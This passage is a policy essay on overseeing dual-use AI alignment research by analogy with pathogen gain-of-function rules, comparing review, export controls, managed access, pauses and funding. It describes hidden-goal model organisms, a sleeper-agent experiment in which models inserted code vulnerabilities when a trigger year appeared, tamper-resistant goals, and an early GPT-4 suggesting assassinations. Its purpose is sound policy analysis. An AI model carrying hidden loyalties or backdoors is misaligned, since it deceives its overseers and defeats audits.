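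A government could instead require any company that sells it AI to review all of the company's alignment research, just as the 2026 pathogen policy covers privately funded work at institutions that take federal money. But the Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic shows that a government can also use its buying power to weaken a company's limits on how its AI is used.

### Who gains from secrecy

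If a journal withholds the mutations that make a virus airborne, it hinders both terrorists and vaccine researchers but doesn't give anyone much new power over the public. If a company withholds an effective alignment technique, it can still use the technique, and so can a government that can compel its help, but outsiders lose the chance to learn how to detect that use.

An invented example shows what is at stake. Suppose that ten organisations, one of them a leading AI company, could use a new method to plant a hidden loyalty, and that each has a 2% chance of trying. If the method is public, outside experts know what to look for and stop half the attempts. If only the leading company knows the method, nobody stops it. Count the harm from one of the nine smaller organisations as 1 and the harm from the leading company as h. The expected harm is then

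- 9 × 1% + h × 1% if the method is public
- h × 2% if it is secret.

Secrecy is better unless misuse by the leading company would be more than nine times as harmful as misuse by one of the other nine companies. That is a large difference, but a company far ahead of its rivals might be capable of that much more harm. Secrecy is also much less valuable if the other nine could soon discover the method themselves.

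So secrecy is not always a gift to the powerful, though it can't restrain the organisation that already has the technique.

### Two studies and a translated list

Two hypothetical studies show how the US pathogen procedure of July 2026 would handle alignment research. In the tamper-resistance study, a university team wants to train an open model to refuse to help with weapons, so that undoing the training would cost an attacker $1 million. In the hidden-goal study, another team wants to train an AI agent that secretly favours one company while doing office work, then test which auditing methods expose it.

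The real policy covers biological agents, so it would apply to neither study. Suppose Congress extended it to AI and translated its seven prohibited outcomes as closely as possible.

| Outcome in the pathogen policy | Nearest counterpart in a model | Tamper-resistance study | Hidden-goal study |
|---|---|---|---|
| More harmful agent | Model more inclined to do harm | No | Yes |
| Weaker immunity or vaccine | Safety training that no longer works | Possibly, if someone protects a bad goal | Possibly |
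| Resistance to treatment, or harder to detect | Goal that is harder to correct or find | Yes | Yes |
| More stable or transmissible | Behaviour that lasts, or spreads to later models | Yes | Possibly |
| Wider range of hosts | Behaviour that works in more kinds of model | Possibly | No |
| More susceptible population | People who are easier to manipulate | No | No |
| Extinct agent recreated | Old flaw restored | No | No |

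The tamper-resistance study matches as many outcomes as the hidden-goal study, even though it is meant to make models safer. Stability and resistance to treatment are almost always bad in a virus, but whether they are good or bad in a model depends on the goal they protect.

### The tamper-resistance study, step by step

1. **Attestation.** The lead researcher decides whether the study is on the list. It aims to make a behaviour more stable, so it matches an outcome. But the policy also requires a risk of serious harm to society, and the behaviour here is a refusal to help with weapons. She could honestly attest that the study is harmless.
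2. **Institutional analysis.** If she reports a possible danger, she and her university's committee compare risks and benefits. The method could make open models safer. It could also help someone lock in a mistake or a hidden loyalty. Nobody has good figures for either.
3. **Mitigation plan.** The funding agency asks how the team will avoid the dangerous outcome. A virologist can often switch to a weaker strain. This team could protect a harmless habit, such as answering in rhyme, but readers could still use the method to protect something else. A plan that reliably prevented this would mean abandoning the study.
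4. **Independent review.** The review body's experts may understand the method better than the committee did, but they can't know what goals other people will use it to protect.
5. **Funding and checks.** If the agency funds the study, the committee's yearly checks cover the team's own experiments and not what readers do with the results.
6. **Stopping.** The team must stop if the work may have become dangerous. A flu team might stop when a ferret in the next cage falls ill. This team could stop if the method turned out to preserve a planted loyalty as well as a refusal, but it would have to run that test to find out.

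The rules would cover every successful study of tamper resistance if read strictly and almost none if read loosely, so neither reading would separate good research from bad.

Early review could still improve the study. A reviewer could ask the team to use the method only to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model, where lasting protection is easiest to justify, or to develop a way to reverse the training and publish it with the method. The reviewer could also insist that the team keep a copy of the model without this training.

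### Models trained to misbehave

Researchers call a model like the one in the hidden-goal study a "model organism", after the fruit flies and mice that biologists study in place of people. Guest and colleagues list research on these models among the alignment work that may reduce large-scale risks much more than it makes AI useful. It can show how a failure might develop and help researchers decide which safeguards to work on.

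In a 2024 experiment, a team led by researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when a prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived ordinary safety training, which developers might otherwise have assumed would remove it. With their 108 misaligned models, Africa and Mani similarly found that a supposedly harmless training method could strengthen some flaws.

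Gain-of-function researchers make the pathogens they fear in order to prepare for them, and alignment researchers plant unwanted goals in models for the same reason. In both fields, what researchers make may differ from what would arise on its own. The NSABB's dissenters thought that bird flu might evolve differently in nature, and a goal planted on purpose may be easier to find or remove than one that arises by accident.

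The dangers are less alike, because an escaped virus can spread without anyone's help, while a small misaligned model does nothing until someone runs it. A very capable agent with internet access would be closer to a virus, especially if it could copy itself to other computers.

The hidden-goal study would stop at the first step of the procedure. The team is deliberately making a harmful, hard-to-detect model, so an honest researcher would have to report it. If reviewers thought the model could do serious harm, the study would be banned outright and never reach the independent body. The pathogen policy lets reviewers weigh contributions to vaccines and treatments, and the team could argue that better audits are the equivalent.

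The team would more likely redesign the study to qualify for the middle category, which requires review but allows funding. It could use a less capable model and disconnect it from the internet. The committee and the independent body could then examine specifics such as the model's abilities, who can copy the weights and when the team will delete them.

Several safeguards that the U.S. government lists for pathogen research would work for alignment research almost unchanged, including strong cybersecurity, limits on physical access and warning a journal before submitting a paper. The rule on stopping research would also work, because the team could agree to report any harmful action the model takes outside the test or any missing copy of its weights.

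A list of prohibited outcomes could catch a proposal to build a deliberately misaligned model, because the harmful behaviour is part of the proposal. It could not sensibly catch a tamper-resistance method, which may be more useful to someone who wants to control a model for years. A ban based on the list would mostly stop researchers who study harmful models openly, and they produce some of the best evidence about how to find hidden goals.

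### Institutional review in China

China has begun to require reviews of AI research before it starts. Geopolitechs' *China Issues New Rules on AI Ethics Review and Support* includes an unofficial translation of measures that ten government agencies issued in April 2026. Universities, companies and other organisations that do AI research must set up ethics committees. Researchers whose work may raise ethical risks must submit their plans, including their data sources and how their algorithms work.

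A committee normally has 30 days to approve the project, require changes or reject it. It then reviews the project at least once a year in most cases. For activities on a government list, a group of outside experts must also examine the committee's opinion, and later reviews usually take place every six months. Small organisations can use a local service centre instead of their own committee.

This suggests that reviewing AI projects in advance is administratively feasible, though it is too early to know how carefully the committees do it. One of the six review criteria is whether users can control a system and intervene in its operation. A committee that took this criterion seriously would ask the tamper-resistance team who could correct the model if its goals turned out to be wrong.

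None of the criteria covers whose goals a system will serve. They do cover bias and human well-being, but the local or national authorities that organise the expert reviews are part of the same state that tells chatbot companies which political answers to avoid. A committee might stop a careless company from releasing an unreliable system and still approve better methods of censorship.

### Export controls on models and methods

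On 16 October 2026, China proposed adding 40 technologies to its list of prohibited and restricted exports. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that 23 of them involve AI. The public could comment until 15 November. Exporters must register certain transfers of the technologies until the final list takes effect.

Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) says the prohibited items would include core technologies of models trained on sensitive national data and of agents that serve national defence. According to Xinhua, they also include methods for using AI to generate malicious code. The commerce ministry told Xinhua that it wanted to keep dangerous technology away from malicious groups and keep AI under human control.

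For other large models, the draft uses measurable thresholds. The Chinese magazine 南风窗 (2026) reports that a model's core technology would be restricted if the model met any one of these conditions:

- Its training used at least 10²⁶ operations.
- It has at least 2 trillion weights.
- It ranks among the ten most capable in the world.

A threshold like this would be hard to write for an alignment technique. Constitutional AI, for example, has no size of its own, and developers can use it on a small model or a large one. A government could base the threshold on how much retraining a protected behaviour survives, but that would restrict the best safety methods first.

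The draft also exempts technology already public through open-source releases or academic papers. Companies that want to release new technology as open source would get automatic licences, which the ministry says would make approval almost immediate. 南风窗 gives the example of Kimi K3 and Qwen3.8-Max, two models that exceed the 2-trillion threshold but whose open versions would face no real restriction. ERNIE 5.0, a closed model of similar size, would not qualify for the exemption.

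RLHF, constitutional AI and the published steering methods would be exempt for the same reason. An unpublished technique might fall under the controls if it were part of a restricted model. But the controls apply to transfers abroad, so they would not affect a government's use of the technique at home.

The United States has already used export controls on particular models. On 12 June 2026, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before exporting its Mythos and Fable models or giving any foreign person access to them. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the order covered even Anthropic's foreign employees and calls the step unprecedented. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that Anthropic responded by disabling the models for everyone. According to the Washington Examiner's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s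 advanced Mythos and Fable models*, the government lifted the controls after the company added more safeguards.

The order took effect quickly because one company controlled access to both models. Nobody could have cut off access to a published method that way. American law might also make it harder to restrict published methods. In a 1996 encryption case, a federal district court in California ruled that the Constitution protects source code as speech. In 2000, the government removed most of its limits on exporting open-source encryption.

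### Restricted access and pauses

Managed access suits research on misaligned models much better than it suits general techniques. A team could publicly report that an audit failed but share the weights, the training data and any secret trigger phrase only with vetted auditors. Other researchers would know about the weakness, and the people best placed to fix it could study the model.

A training method is harder to restrict, because its main steps may fit on a page. Guest and colleagues suggest that researchers could sometimes share a finding only with people who are building safeguards. Their suggestion concerns findings that also make AI more capable, but it could also apply to findings that help someone instil a harmful goal. They warn that restricted sharing will often be inappropriate, because it conflicts with scientific openness and makes results harder to check and build on. Less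 checking would be a serious problem for tamper resistance, where outside tests have found defences much weaker than their developers reported.

A pause is easiest when few people do the work and they have a definite task to complete before resuming. In 1974, leading biologists called for a voluntary pause in some genetic engineering, and the next year they agreed on safety rules at a conference in Asilomar, California. About 40 researchers began the 2012 pause in bird flu research.

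A general pause in alignment research would stop work on safeguards while leaving RLHF and constitutional AI in use. If companies went on making models more capable during the pause, the risk from misaligned systems would probably grow. A narrower pause could make sense. For example, companies could pause training the most capable agents to have hidden goals until auditors agree on how to contain such agents. Only a few companies could do that work, so they could agree on a pause more easily.

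### How the tools compare

| Tool | For techniques that serve any goal | For deliberately misaligned models | Main reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of dangerous experiments | Poor | Fair | A list can describe a harmful model, but a technique's harm depends on the goal |
| Funding conditions | Poor | Fair | They reach universities more easily than companies that pay for their own research |
| Institutional review | Fair | Good | Reviewers can change a study early, but may work for the people who would misuse it |
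| Independent board | Fair | Good | It can resist a company's leaders if it has legal power and isn't under political control |
| Redaction or managed access | Poor | Good | A method is easy to copy from a paper, but a team can keep weights and data private |
| Moratorium | Poor | Fair, if narrow | A broad pause stops safety work and leaves existing techniques in use |
| Export control | Poor | Fair | It can restrict a model that one company holds, but not a published method |

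These ratings concern how well each tool could work, so a tool rated "good" may still be unnecessary. For example, a full independent review of a small model that has learned to be sarcastic would not be worth the time. The tools become more useful for the misaligned models as those models become more capable.

The ratings for general techniques assume that researchers will want to publish, as they usually have. If companies started keeping their best alignment methods secret for commercial reasons, export controls and managed access would have more to restrict. An independent board would also matter more, because outsiders would have no other way to learn what the methods could do.

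### Evans's case for looking beyond the experiment

Problems with lists have led some critics to question the idea of a special category of dangerous research. Sam Weiss Evans argued in *When All Research Is Dual Use* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2022) that all research is inherently dual-use, and that oversight should therefore consider its social setting, including who funds it, which questions researchers ask and whose security the rules protect.

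Evans begins with a drug-discovery team whose AI model designed molecules similar to the nerve agent VX. The team had built models to predict and avoid toxicity, but to prepare a talk for a security conference, it changed one to search for more toxic molecules. In under six hours, the model produced 40,000 molecules that were probably lethal. The researchers wrote that the possibility of misuse had "never previously struck" them.

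The drug project closely resembles steering a language model, because in both, someone can reverse the goal and keep the method. A list of dangerous pathogens would not have caught the project, because its stated aim was to make medicines safer. Evans thinks current rules focus mostly on research that officials already know is worrying, while new threats are most likely to come from areas that get little attention.

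The remedies are mostly changes to training, funding and peer review. Evans cites iGEM, a competition that teaches about 6,000 synthetic biology students a year to consider the social context of their projects. At DARPA, the US defence research agency, advisory groups on legal, ethical and dual-use questions have influenced what the agency funds and how researchers do the work. The US Department of Energy's Joint Genome Institute includes security, legal and social science experts in its project reviews.

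For alignment research, this could mean including a journalist who has worked under censorship or an official who runs elections on the panel reviewing the tamper-resistance study. They might ask who could change the model's goals later, which an engineer concerned with stopping terrorists might overlook. Evans also wants reviewers to consider whose liberty a rule protects, which is useful when a government describes its own censorship as safety.

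Calling all research dual-use has a practical weakness, because it doesn't help a reviewer decide which project to examine first. NeurIPS asked every author to consider the social consequences of their work, and most spent less than two hours doing so. Evans says lists will remain essential even though their usefulness is very limited. The essay proposes that funders try different forms of oversight and publish what they learn, but it has no evidence yet that these would prevent more harm.

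Pannu and colleagues agree with Evans that lists of pathogens miss new dangers. They would concentrate on a few capabilities that could cause a catastrophe, while Evans would have everyone pay more attention to security. Their approach is better for biological AI models, because experts can describe the worst outcomes and test for them. Evans's approach is better for general alignment techniques, because the danger depends on who uses the technique and for what. A short list would still help with a few extreme results, such as a hidden loyalty that no known audit can detect.

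### Choosing which research to fund

A funder can choose a better project without proving that the alternative is dangerous. Guest and colleagues recommend that governments and charities support alignment work that greatly reduces accidents or misuse relative to how much it makes AI more useful. Companies already have good reasons to pay for usefulness, since customers notice it quickly and the company earns the money, but much of the harm from a catastrophe would fall on other people.

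They also warn funders about what they call the "bad principal problem", in which the person or group that controls an aligned system wants to misuse it. Their main remedies are to keep powerful systems away from such people, punish misuse and make society harder to attack. But they also suggest assessing each project for ways it could increase risk, and those could include helping a bad principal.

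Two of their examples show why that assessment matters. They list research on making AI honest and less inclined to seek power as promising ways to reduce risk. Zou and colleagues' steering methods did both, but also made models less honest and more inclined to seek power when the researchers changed the steering direction. A project's subject is therefore a poor guide to whether its method will help only good users.

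A funder could begin with a rough comparison like this one.

| Project | Accidents | Misuse by users | Misuse by the model's owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better instruction-following | Reduces | May increase | May increase |
| Training to refuse dangerous requests | Little effect | Reduces | Little effect |
| Keeping dangerous knowledge out of training data | Little effect | Reduces | Little effect |
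| Tamper-resistant goals | Could go either way | Reduces for open models | May increase |
| Audits for hidden goals | Reduces | Little effect | Reduces, if outsiders can run them |

Guest and colleagues give an example of how the first project could increase misuse. An early version of GPT-4, trained only to be helpful, suggested assassinating leading figures in AI when a tester posed as a radical who wanted to slow the field down. OpenAI trained the released version to be less harmful as well as helpful.

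Audits for hidden goals rank highest, because they could reveal both an accidental flaw and a deliberately instilled loyalty. But they are still partly goal-neutral, since a dictator could use the same audit to find out whether a military AI system would refuse to fire on protesters, and then train the refusal away. Funders can reduce this problem by supporting audits that work with limited access to a model, along with independent groups to run them, so that the model's owner isn't the only one who can audit it.

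Judging projects this way takes expertise, and people will disagree. Some reviewers of Guest and colleagues' paper disputed its examples of promising research. Applicants may also describe ordinary product work as safety research to get a grant. Guest and colleagues suggest asking applicants to explain in detail how a project reduces risk, and having outside experts look for flaws in the explanation.
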